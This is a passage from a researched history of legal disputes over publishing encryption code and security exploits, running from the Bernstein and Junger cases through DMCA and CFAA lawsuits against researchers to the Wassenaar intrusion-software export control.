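The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one in May 1999. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher explained that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into the ones and zeros of object code. Cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. If mathematicians needed a licence to publish equations, she wrote, nobody would doubt that the requirement was a prior restraint.

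The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can operate a machine without telling the user anything. Fletcher thought this argument was too broad. In her view, a text does not lose constitutional protection just because it can also operate a machine. Computers would soon respond to spoken commands, she pointed out, and that should not give officials the power to license speech. A prompt to an AI model is a command of this kind, in ordinary English.

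Fletcher decided that the code was speech, then examined how the government licensed it. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no further guidance. She considered this hardly better than no standard at all. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court had held that officials who license speech must decide within a short fixed time and that applicants must be able to appeal promptly to a court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide, but it could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants who lost could appeal within the department, which had no firm deadline for deciding appeals, but they could not go to court.

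In 1978, Justice Department lawyers warned the White House that the export rules lacked such safeguards. The government still had not added them 21 years later, and it never tried to meet the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case.

The judges decided much less than the slogan "code is speech" implies. Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she offered no opinion on object code, which is what most users run. She objected to a licensing system with unlimited discretion, no firm deadlines and no review by a court. The ruling would not necessarily have blocked Congress from creating a system with clear criteria and quick access to a judge.

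Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein and other academics used source code to express ideas, but he thought they were a small minority and that most people who obtained encryption code wanted to keep their messages secret, not discuss the code. He compared source code to a tool for building a machine, and noted that the rules also covered encryption hardware but did not restrict printed articles. He thought Bernstein could argue that the government had violated his own rights, but could not have the whole scheme struck down on behalf of everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

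Nelson was probably right about how most people used encryption code. But his remedy would have left each researcher to bring a separate lawsuit, and Bernstein's had already lasted four years. Among the others who had given the court statements, one said the State Department had found that he had broken the rules by posting an encryption program online, and another said he had censored his own work.

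### How the case ended

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of 11 judges. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed and withdrew Fletcher's opinion in a one-paragraph order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The opinion had been law for less than five months, and it is no longer a precedent in any court. Popular accounts often end with Bernstein's victory and leave out the withdrawal. The First Amendment Encyclopedia, for example, calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment but does not mention what happened afterwards.

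The larger panel never heard the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department exempted most publicly available source code from licensing, and in April the Ninth Circuit sent the lawsuit back to Patel. Bernstein filed a new complaint in 2002, arguing that the remaining rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing that October, a Justice Department lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, assured the court that the government did not want researchers at conferences to email officials every time they changed an algorithm. He also said book publishers didn't need licences.

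Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return to court if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on a law blog, describes the government's strategy as relaxing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down and promising not to prosecute people whom the rules still covered. Whether or not this was planned, it prevented a final ruling. Bernstein was free to publish, but later researchers facing a licensing scheme could not cite his case as binding precedent.

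### Junger v. Daley

The appeals ruling that survived came from a case that looked weaker. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but he would need a licence to export an electronic copy with controlled software in it. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, for much the same reasons Nelson later gave in his dissent.

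In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

Martin gave the government more latitude to regulate code than Fletcher had. She had treated the rules as a licensing system for speech and struck them down because they lacked safeguards. He wrote that courts should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them. Martin did not decide whether it had, and sent the case back to the district court to consider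 the new rules. As a result, no appeals court ruling that the encryption controls were unconstitutional is still in force.

### The 2000 relaxation

The White House announced the change of policy on September 16, 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion. The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. Most encryption software in electronic form still needed an export licence unless an exception applied, as the Sixth Circuit noted, but the exceptions had become very broad.

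| What someone wanted to export | State Department rules, to 1996 | Commerce Department rules of December 1996 | Rules of January 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code in a printed book | No licence | No licence, though the department reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan | No licence |
| The same code on a disk | Licence | Licence | No licence if the code was publicly available and the author notified the government |
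| The same code on a public website | Unclear, as Zimmermann found | Licence, unless the site kept foreigners out | No licence if the author sent the government the web address |
| A finished commercial product | Licence, in practice for keys of up to 40 bits | Keys of up to 56 bits after one review, if the company promised to develop key recovery | Any key length after one review, for most customers |

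Key recovery meant building in a way for someone other than the user, such as an investigator with a warrant, to obtain the key.

### Why the government gave way

McClure credits the Ninth Circuit's ruling with helping the opponents of export controls to win, and the timing fits, since the White House changed course four months later. But no court order ever forced the government to allow an export. After Patel ruled against the State Department's rules in 1996, the government continued to control exports under the Commerce Department's. *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), written by lawyers for FindLaw in May 1999, predicted that the Ninth Circuit's ruling would force a rethink if it stood, but called that "a huge 'if'".

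The lawsuits probably explain the exemption for public source code, which gave Karn what he had asked for and made Bernstein's appeal pointless. But neither man had sued over finished products, so the lawsuits do not explain why companies could suddenly export those with keys of any length.

Companies had been asking for looser export controls for years. Selling one product at home and a weaker one abroad was often impractical, as Monteiro notes, so American firms either gave all their customers weak encryption or lost foreign sales. The Clinton administration's alternative was the Clipper chip of 1993, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while government agencies kept copies of the keys. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against it, and companies expected foreign customers to refuse any product that the US government could unlock. The key recovery condition of 1996 had the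 same drawback. In the Bernstein appeal, RSA Data Security and others argued in a brief listed by EFF that the controls also harmed national security, by weakening security at home and encouraging foreigners to write good encryption software.

The administration had its own reasons to listen, because it wanted American firms to dominate internet commerce, which the Commerce Department had expected to be worth about $1.4 trillion by 2003 (Whittaker, 2024, *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*). Customers would not type in their credit card numbers without encryption. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) likewise interprets the history of these controls as a contest between security and trade.

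Foreign products made the controls harder to defend. By the late 1990s, the code on Karn's disk had been on websites outside the United States for years. In his 1996 order, Clinton acknowledged that comparable products might be available abroad but asserted that exports could do harm even so. That is possible, because a cipher built into popular American software reaches many people who would never look for a foreign one. But then the controls could only keep encryption from people who weren't trying very hard to get it. The European Union removed its internal controls on encryption later in 2000, too late to explain the January rules, and the United States then relaxed its rules for exports to EU countries.

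The National Research Council's 1996 report mattered because many members of the committee that wrote it came from intelligence and law enforcement, and critics had expected little from them. The committee concluded that US policy was inadequate for "the information security requirements of an information society" and recommended making products that used 56-bit DES easy to export. Inman had told Congress in 1980 that the evidence for restraint was secret, but most of the committee's members had received secret briefings and still disagreed with the policy. They also thought that the public could debate it properly without the classified details. The government allowed 56-bit exports within months, though only for companies that promised to develop key recovery. In July 1998, a machine that EFF had built for less than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days, so 56-bit encryption no longer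 offered customers much protection.

Trade was probably the strongest of these pressures, because it explains the broadest part of the relaxation and because companies could keep lobbying whatever the courts decided. The lawsuits helped researchers in particular. Without them, the government might have relaxed controls on commercial products but still required academics to ask permission to post their code.

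### FREAK and Logjam

The controls left a weakness in the web that lasted 15 years after they ended. To serve foreign customers in the 1990s, software companies added "export-grade" modes to the protocol that encrypts web connections. These modes used deliberately short keys, including public keys of only 512 bits. That was weak even then, because public-key systems need much longer keys than ciphers like DES. There was no reason to keep the export modes after 2000, but many websites never turned them off.

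In March 2015 a team from Microsoft, the French research institute INRIA and other institutions announced an attack called FREAK. Someone controlling the network between a browser and a website could force the connection into an export mode and then break the key, which took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7% of websites with certificates trusted by browsers still accepted the export keys, including the NSA's site.

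Two months later many of the same researchers announced Logjam, which exploited the export version of Diffie-Hellman key exchange. It affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains and 3.4% of all sites with trusted certificates. These figures include every site that would accept a weak key, whether or not anyone attacked it. An attacker also needed a position on the network and, for FREAK, a victim whose browser had a particular bug, as Apple's Safari and the standard Android browser did.

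The people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to affect. The officials who set the 512-bit limit could not remove it from software already installed.

### Did the controls work?

The controls did not stop determined people from getting strong encryption, but they may well have delayed its use by everyone else. That delay would have greatly helped the NSA, which could read messages sent unencrypted even if the senders knew about PGP. The National Research Council concluded that export rules were indirectly restricting encryption inside the United States, since many companies sold the same product at home and abroad. If strong encryption had been legal to export in 1991, email programs and browsers might have used it by default from the start.

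The length of the delay is hard to determine. Monteiro cites figures showing that the share of internet traffic using the standard web encryption protocol rose from 40% in 2016 to 80% in 2019. Apple and WhatsApp did not announce default end-to-end encryption, which keeps even the company from reading users' data, until 2014. By then companies had been free to export encryption for more than a decade, so most of the later delay must have had causes other than export restrictions. One may have been weak demand, which Inman recalled from the years after 1977.

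Whittaker, who runs the encrypted messaging service Signal, argues that the companies quickly encrypted payments but left messages readable because they made money by collecting data about their users. In her view, the campaigners of the 1990s treated the government as the only threat to privacy and trusted the market to protect it. The result, she says, was to "trade privacy for encryption". Governments could then ask companies for the data. In 2022, for example, Meta gave police in Nebraska unencrypted Facebook messages that helped to convict a mother and daughter over an abortion.

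Whittaker suspects that the security services gave up their controls partly because they expected to get data this way, but says she has no hard proof. Her main argument, that the right to publish strong encryption did not oblige any company to use it, does not depend on this suspicion. She still counts the end of the controls as a win, since the alternative might have been a government-approved cipher with a back door.

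## Lawsuits to stop researchers presenting exploits, 2001–2026

In 1998, while Bernstein was still fighting the encryption controls, Congress gave private companies their own way to stop people from publishing code. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) let copyright owners sue anyone who broke the digital locks on films, music and software, or helped others break them. Since then film studios, a router maker, a transit authority, a carmaker and a seller of phone-hacking tools have gone to court under this law and several others to keep exploits from the public.

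### What the plaintiffs relied on

The DMCA prohibits circumvention, which means getting past a lock such as encryption or a password without the copyright owner's permission. It also prohibits trafficking, which means offering the public a technology primarily designed for circumvention. A program can be illegal even if nobody has used it to make a pirate copy, because Congress wanted to stop piracy before anyone had copied anything, as the Second Circuit explained in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). The act's exceptions for encryption research and security testing are narrow. An encryption researcher must first try to get permission, and a security tester needs the consent of whoever owns or runs the computer.

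Computer-misuse laws punish people who enter computers without authorisation. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, also prohibits sending a program or information that damages a computer, and lets victims sue. Other countries have similar laws, and some have used them against people who reported flaws. *Research Threats*, an online archive that openly sides with researchers, describes a German court fining a programmer €3,000 after the programmer discovered that a software company had left customer data exposed. In Malta, police raided the homes of students who had reported flaws in a timetable app and given the company 90 days to fix them.

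A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. American law forbids obtaining it by theft or by breaking a promise of confidentiality, but anyone may discover the same thing independently or by taking apart a product they have bought. The English law of confidence is similar, and also binds people who should have realised that information reached them through someone else's wrongdoing. Under either law, a case depends largely on how the researcher got the information, and the danger of publishing it may matter less or not at all.

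### Felten and the music industry

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of record labels and technology companies, invited the public to break the systems it was considering for protecting music. Four of these were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording that would control whether a player could play a copy. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, reported that it had defeated all four. The organisers offered prizes of up to $10,000 to people who would keep their methods confidential, but Felten's team turned down the money so that it could publish.

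The team planned to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. About two weeks beforehand, Matthew Oppenheim of the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to Felten that publication could expose the team to legal action under the DMCA. Felten withdrew the paper, although a website had already posted a leaked copy. The association then said it had never intended to sue, and Felten presented the work at another conference in August.

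Felten had meanwhile asked a federal court to declare that publishing was legal. The judge dismissed the case in November because nobody was threatening him any more. The dispute therefore produced no definitive interpretation of the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* noted. The letter had delayed the talk by less than four months, without any court considering whether its threat was justified. The music group suspended its work that year without choosing a system.

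The FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in July 2001 after he gave a talk in Las Vegas on weaknesses in Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors charged him with trafficking in a program his employer sold for unlocking the books. They later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted his employer in December 2002.

### Universal v. Corley

Film studios did not release movies on DVD until they had an encryption scheme to prevent copying, the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each licensed player contained secret keys for unscrambling the discs. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from one player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that unscrambled a DVD and saved the film as an ordinary file. He seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player.

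Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, wrote about DeCSS on its website that November and included the program at the end of the article. He testified that you have to "show your evidence" because readers of a magazine like his expect it. Hundreds of other sites posted the program around the same time. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, but some sites refused, and in January 2000 eight studios sued Corley. After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan permanently barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

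The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld both bans in November 2001. Judge Jon Newman agreed with Corley that computer code can be speech. But he compared DeCSS to a skeleton key, because a person could run it without understanding anything it expressed. He concluded that the DMCA restricted the program for what it did, not for any idea in it. Such a restriction must serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, a far easier test to meet than the one from the Pentagon Papers case. The court held that the ban on posting met it.

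The government had lost a similar argument in *Bernstein*, where officials could refuse a licence almost at will. Corley faced a fixed rule and had a full trial before the court issued the permanent order. A researcher who relies on the slogan "code is speech" may therefore defeat a licensing requirement but lose a lawsuit brought by a company.

The ban did not make DeCSS hard to find. Kaplan had considered the objection that a ban would be futile, but thought that excusing Corley because others were also breaking the law would set a bad example. That is a reasonable argument for enforcing a law, but the ban gave the studios little practical protection. CSS remained broken because they could not replace it without making millions of existing players useless.

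The DVD industry also sued in California under trade secret law and won an injunction. A state appeals court lifted it in 2004 because the program had spread so widely that the industry probably no longer had a secret to protect. The DMCA has no such limit, so a ban under it can continue long after the code is widely available.

Sony sued George Hotz under the DMCA after he worked out the security key for its PlayStation 3. In January 2011 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered him to stop publishing his tools and hand over his computers, according to The Register's *Court orders seizure of PS3 hacker's computers* (2011). By the time Hotz settled that spring and accepted a permanent injunction, many other people had copied the key.

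### Michael Lynn and Cisco

Michael Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems, a company that looked for flaws in other firms' products. In 2005 he found a way to run his own code on Cisco routers, the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. Many engineers had assumed that an attacker could crash these routers but not take them over. That April, Cisco had fixed the particular flaw he used, but it had not told customers how serious it was.

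Lynn was scheduled to speak at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on July 27. His employer first supported the talk, then agreed with Cisco to cancel it. Workers cut his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. He argued that someone had stolen Cisco's source code the year before, so criminals might already be working on the same attack.

Cisco and Lynn's former employer sued him and the conference that day, alleging copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets. The parties settled by the next evening. Lynn accepted a permanent court order barring him from discussing the material further, and the organisers gave up their video of the talk. Copies of the slides soon appeared online, and lawyers sent letters to the websites that hosted them. Cisco issued a public advisory about the flaw two days after the talk.

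The permanent order against Lynn came only after he had told a room full of security specialists what he had found. The attempt to cancel the talk drew far more attention to it than a conference presentation normally gets, and customers learned from the dispute that they needed to install Cisco's update.

### One smart card chip, two lawsuits

NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, had sold about a billion of its MIFARE Classic chips by 2008. The chips controlled doors in office buildings and stored fares on travel cards in London, Boston and the Netherlands. NXP kept the chip's cipher secret, but two German researchers examined the chip under a microscope and described part of the cipher at a conference in December 2007. A team at Radboud University in Nijmegen then recovered the whole cipher and found that an attacker could clone cards cheaply.

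The university told NXP and the Dutch government in March 2008 and planned to publish its paper that October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block publication, claiming copyright in the cipher and warning of harm to its customers. On July 18 the court refused. It gave great weight to freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights and to the public's interest in learning about a serious defect. It also held that any damage to NXP came from selling a weak chip. The university had helped its case by giving several months' notice. The paper came out on schedule, and transport operators replaced their cards over the following years.

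Three weeks after the Dutch ruling, Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students, Zack Anderson, R. J. Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa. For a class taught by Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, they had studied the city's paper tickets and its plastic CharlieCard, which used the MIFARE Classic chip. They were about to speak at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and said they would leave out details needed to ride for free.

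On August 9, the day before the talk, Judge Douglas Woodlock ordered the students not to provide information that would help anyone attack the fare system. He relied on the CFAA's ban on transmitting harmful information, which he thought could cover a talk. The students cancelled the talk, but everyone at the conference had already received their slides on a disc, and the authority had attached their confidential report to its own public court filing.

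The authority wanted to keep the students silent for five months while it worked on a fix. On August 19 Judge George O'Toole refused, because he thought the CFAA covered sending code or information to a computer, not speaking to an audience. The authority dropped the suit that autumn and later agreed to work with the students.

The order had been in force for ten days, just long enough to prevent the talk, and it did not lead to a lasting fix. In August 2023 four teenagers told the same conference how they had built on the 2008 research to get free rides with the CharlieCard. This time the authority met them beforehand and did not sue.

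### Volkswagen v. Garcia

A few years later, Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult of the Radboud team worked with Baris Ege on another secret cipher. It was part of Megamos Crypto, a chip that Volkswagen and many other carmakers used in car keys to prove to the car that the right key is present. Without that proof, an immobiliser keeps the engine from starting. The researchers found weaknesses that could let a thief start the engine without the real key.

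The researchers told the chip's maker in November 2012 and planned to present their paper in Washington the following August. Volkswagen learned of the paper only in May and asked the High Court in London to stop its publication. The company offered to accept a version without the cipher, but the researchers thought the paper would be worth little if other scientists could not check it.

Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction on June 25, 2013. The researchers had got the cipher by analysing Tango Programmer, a program for copying car keys that a Bulgarian company had sold online since 2009. Birss thought the program's makers had probably obtained the cipher improperly, and that the academics should have realised this. He said he would have had no objection if the academics had sliced open a chip and worked out the cipher themselves. He also decided that, until a full trial, protecting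 millions of car owners from the risk of theft mattered more than academic freedom.

The parties negotiated without going to trial, and the paper appeared in August 2015 without one sentence that described part of the chip's calculations. If such a small cut was enough to satisfy Volkswagen, a similar compromise might have been possible in 2013, though by 2015 the company had also gained two years. Volkswagen said its newest models resisted the attack, but cars already on the road still had the old chips, and a thief could have bought Tango Programmer throughout the dispute.

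### The usbliter8 order

On June 18, 2026, the Spanish security firm Paradigm Shift Technology published usbliter8, an exploit for iPhones with Apple's A12 and A13 chips, including the XS, XR and 11. An attacker with the phone in hand can use it to take control before the operating system loads. No software update can remove the flaw, because it is in the hardware, according to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips still running* (2026). Newer iPhones do not have the flaw. Paradigm Shift said it had coordinated the disclosure with Apple, according to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026).

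Magnet Forensics, not Apple, sued Paradigm Shift. Magnet is a rival firm that makes GrayKey, a tool police use to unlock phones. It says that Mario Del Gaudio spent his time as an engineer there, from November 2023 to November 2024, on the same flaw and then took the secret to Paradigm Shift. After Paradigm Shift ignored its letters, Magnet sued the company and Del Gaudio on July 7 in the federal court in Atlanta. Its claims include misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of contract, according to *Magnet Forensics sues former contractor for leaking iPhone exploit* (2026), a forum post by someone who had bought the court papers.

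On July 21, Judge Victoria Calvert granted an emergency injunction ordering Paradigm Shift to delete its article, the exploit code and related materials, as Cult of Mac's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* reported. She refused to let Magnet search the defendants' computers and accounts immediately. She noted that Del Gaudio might have recreated the exploit from memory without copying any files. The lawsuit itself was still undecided in late July. If Paradigm Shift can show that it found the flaw without using Magnet's work, the trade secret claim should fail, since the law allows independent discovery.

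The plaintiffs in the earlier cases generally wanted their own products or systems to be secure, whereas Magnet had a commercial interest in the flaw staying open. *Фірма, що займається хакерством iPhone, звинувачує колишнього працівника за крадіжку секретів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes court records in which Magnet complained that publication had alerted Apple and reduced the flaw's value to Magnet's customers. Taking the code offline may hinder some phone thieves, but the law protected Magnet's investment in a secret, and iPhone owners had no part in the case. If Magnet had kept the flaw secret, they would not have known that their phones had a flaw they could fix only by replacing the phone.

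### Which orders held

| Case | Legal basis | What happened in court | Was the material already out? | Was the flaw fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, 2001 | DMCA | A threat only; the judge dismissed Felten's own suit | Yes, a leaked copy | No; the industry abandoned the project |
| Corley, 2001 | DMCA | Permanent ban upheld | Yes, on hundreds of sites | No |
| Lynn, 2005 | Copyright and trade secrets | Permanent order by agreement | Yes, he had given the talk | Yes, before the talk |
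| Radboud, 2008 | Copyright and harm to customers | Order refused | In part | Over several years, with new cards |
| MIT students, 2008 | CFAA | Ten-day order, not extended | Yes, the slides | Not fully; others built on the work in 2023 |
| Garcia, 2013 | Breach of confidence | Temporary order; paper out after two years | The cipher was in software on sale, but the paper was not out | In newer cars only |
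| usbliter8, 2026 | Trade secrets and contract | Emergency order in force in late July 2026 | Yes, for almost five weeks | No, not on the affected phones |

Only Volkswagen's court order kept a full account of an attack from the public for long. The company went to court before the researchers had distributed their paper, and the researchers obeyed the order. In the other cases, the plaintiff either lost or got an order after other people already had the material. Someone bound by such an order may still face heavy penalties for repeating what anyone can download.

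Delay is most useful when the maker can repair the product in the meantime. Cisco could send its customers an update, and had done so three months before it went to court. The weakness in the cards, car keys and phones was in their chips, so even a long delay could protect existing owners only by keeping attackers ignorant. Publication also does the most lasting harm in these cases, so Birss's decision is easier to defend than the order in Boston, where the likely loss was unpaid fares.

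### The security research exemptions

The DMCA lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The first exemptions for security research covered specific products, such as music CDs in 2006 and video games in 2010. In October 2015 the Librarian approved a much broader exemption for good-faith research on software in consumer devices, cars and some medical implants, though most of it took effect only a year later. The 2018 version was no longer limited to certain types of device. In 2021 the Librarian dropped a condition under which researchers lost their protection if they broke any other law in the course of their work.

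To qualify, a researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in good faith, take care to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make the product or its users safer. The Justice Department adopted nearly the same definition in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from a company does not qualify. The Supreme Court had already narrowed the CFAA in 2021, in a case about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search.

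Both changes make it safer to look for flaws, but neither gives a general right to publish them. The exemptions apply to circumvention but not to trafficking, so posting a program like DeCSS would still be illegal. In 2024 the Librarian also declined to add an exemption for testing AI models. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sued in 2016 partly because he feared that his planned book on security research would count as trafficking. The government eventually conceded that the book would be legal, so in 2022 an appeals court declined to rule on his claim, leaving him, like Bernstein, with an assurance but no precedent.

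The charging policy gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also does not stop companies from suing under the CFAA. In May 2026 Microsoft criticised a researcher who had published unpatched Windows flaws with exploit code, in a statement that mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and cooperation with law enforcement. Other researchers took this as a threat, according to *Research Threats*. Microsoft later said it did not intend to take legal action over legitimate research alone.

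Neither reform covers lawsuits over contracts, confidentiality or trade secrets, so they would not have protected Lynn in 2005 and do not help Paradigm Shift now. They do not cover state law either. In 2024 a ransomware gang stole data from the city of Columbus, Ohio, and a local researcher, Connor Goodwolf, told a television station how much personal information was in it. The city sued Goodwolf for negligence and invasion of privacy, among other things, and got a temporary order against further discussion of the stolen data.

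## The export control on intrusion software, 2013–2021

Most lawsuits over exploits came from companies that wanted to silence particular researchers. In December 2013, a group of governments created a much broader restriction, largely by accident. They wanted to stop the sale of spyware to repressive regimes, but their wording could require a researcher to get an export licence before helping a foreign company fix its own software.

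These governments belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that keeps common lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It replaced a Cold War body that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) explains that, unlike its predecessor, the Arrangement has no target countries and no member can veto another's exports. Members revise the lists by consensus each December. Each country then writes the changes into its own law and decides which licences to grant, so text that is harmless in one country can be a serious obstacle in another.

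### Why members added spyware to the lists

After the Arab revolutions of 2011, archives of the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance equipment. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, found that Ethiopia had spied on an American citizen in Maryland with technology from Gamma International, a company based in Britain and Germany. Existing export rules did not cover some of these products. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), France and Britain, which had drawn criticism for allowing such sales, each proposed an addition to the lists, and the members adopted both.

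One addition covered systems that search the internet traffic of a whole country or region for information about individuals. It caused little trouble, because a product needed a licence only if it performed every function on a long list. The other covered "intrusion software", which takes over a particular phone or computer.

### How the control could catch a bug report

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the control's definition of intrusion software. A program had to be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or alter data, change "the standard execution path of a program" so that it runs instructions from outside, or do both.

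The members controlled exports of equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, such as the console from which a police officer operates an infected phone. They also controlled "technology" (in export law, technical know-how) for developing intrusion software. They did not list intrusion software itself. If they had, anyone who took an infected laptop abroad might have broken the law, and researchers could not have freely exchanged samples of malicious code.

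Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a web browser made by a Norwegian company and wants the company to fix it.

1. To prove that the flaw is serious, the researcher writes an exploit. It gets past the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious code, and makes the browser run the researcher's instructions. The exploit now meets the definition of intrusion software, even if all it does is open the calculator.
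2. The list does not include the exploit itself, so the researcher can send it.
3. The company's engineers need to know how the exploit works, so the researcher writes an explanation of how to defeat the sandbox and take control. This can count as technology for developing intrusion software.
4. Emailing the explanation to Norway is an export, so the researcher needs a licence. Showing it to a Norwegian engineer in Chicago may require one too, as a deemed export.

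A program the researcher wrote to test the repair by generating variations of the exploit could also need a licence. Bratus and colleagues pointed out that security researchers increasingly work by exchanging such recipes and automated tools, so leaving the exploits themselves uncontrolled did little to help.

The researcher could avoid all of this by posting the explanation online, because the lists exempt information in the public domain. A control meant to keep spyware from dictators therefore burdened coordinated disclosure but not open release.

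### The American draft of 2015

Most members put the new entries into their own law before the United States did. On May 20, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, published a draft rule titled *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The rule would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and it expressly included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology. Officials would normally have refused a licence for any product with a "zero-day" capability, one that exploits flaws the maker does not yet know about, and they could have required applicants to hand over the relevant source code.

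The draft was also stricter than the text the members had agreed on, since it removed an exemption for mass-market software.

The bureau tried to reassure researchers by publishing answers to common questions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found that two of the answers seemed to conflict. Under one, a researcher could send a software maker a working exploit without a licence, but under the other, the rule controlled information on how to prepare an exploit for delivery. The bureau also stressed that anyone could publish without permission. EFF replied that many of the flaws researchers report never become fully public, and asked whether the rule covered a report to a company that planned to fix a flaw quietly.

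By the July deadline, the bureau had received almost 300 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) later summarised the main objections: the entries covered far more than anyone had intended, legitimate security work would need too many licences, and the control on know-how could cripple research. Google was among those that commented. Martin and Willis (2015), of its legal and security teams, estimated that the company would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers in different countries discussed flaws by email, in bug-tracking systems and in person. They wanted a standing exemption for anyone reporting a flaw to the manufacturer.

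Companies had an interest in avoiding paperwork, but human rights groups that supported the control raised many of the same problems. Microsoft partly blamed these problems on the secrecy of the Wassenaar negotiations, which had kept security specialists from debating the wording before members adopted it. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in July 2015.

### A dissertation and a hacking contest

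Researchers in countries where the control already applied had begun to change their plans. Grant Willcox, a student at the University of Northumbria in England, wrote his final-year dissertation on getting past EMET, a free Microsoft tool that protected Windows programs against attack. One of his three exploits defeated all of EMET's protections. When he published the dissertation in the summer of 2015, he left out the pages describing the exploits, partly because he feared breaking the export rules.

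The control was only one reason Willcox withheld the exploits. Posting them openly would have been legal, Threatpost reported, but the university's ethics board prohibited it, and he could have lost his degree. He thought the board might have made the same decision even if the rules had been clear. The control probably did more to stop him from consulting experts abroad than from publishing. When he asked the British customs authority for advice, it referred him to another department.

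Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative sponsored Pwn2Own, a series of contests in which researchers demonstrate new exploits for prize money. The company bought the exploits on the spot and passed the details to the makers of the affected products. Before the March 2015 contest in Vancouver, organisers warned entrants that "exploits are export controlled items" and told them to consult their lawyers, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. The control list did not include exploits themselves, so the warning was overstated, but it shows how even specialists read the control.

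Later that year Hewlett-Packard pulled out of the mobile contest in Japan. Jewel Timpe, a research manager there, told Threatpost that the company saw no clear way to get licences quickly enough for a live contest. Dragos Ruiu, who organised the conference, said Hewlett-Packard had spent about a million dollars on legal advice, a figure Timpe would not confirm.

No government refused a licence in either case. Willcox and Hewlett-Packard held back because they could not tell what the law required, much as Bernstein could not tell whether he needed permission to publish his own paper. National practice also mattered, since Hewlett-Packard still planned to take part in the next contest in Canada, which also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement but had clearer rules. The mobile contest was back in Tokyo by November 2017, as *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced, although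 the members did not amend the text until December.

### The exemptions of 2017

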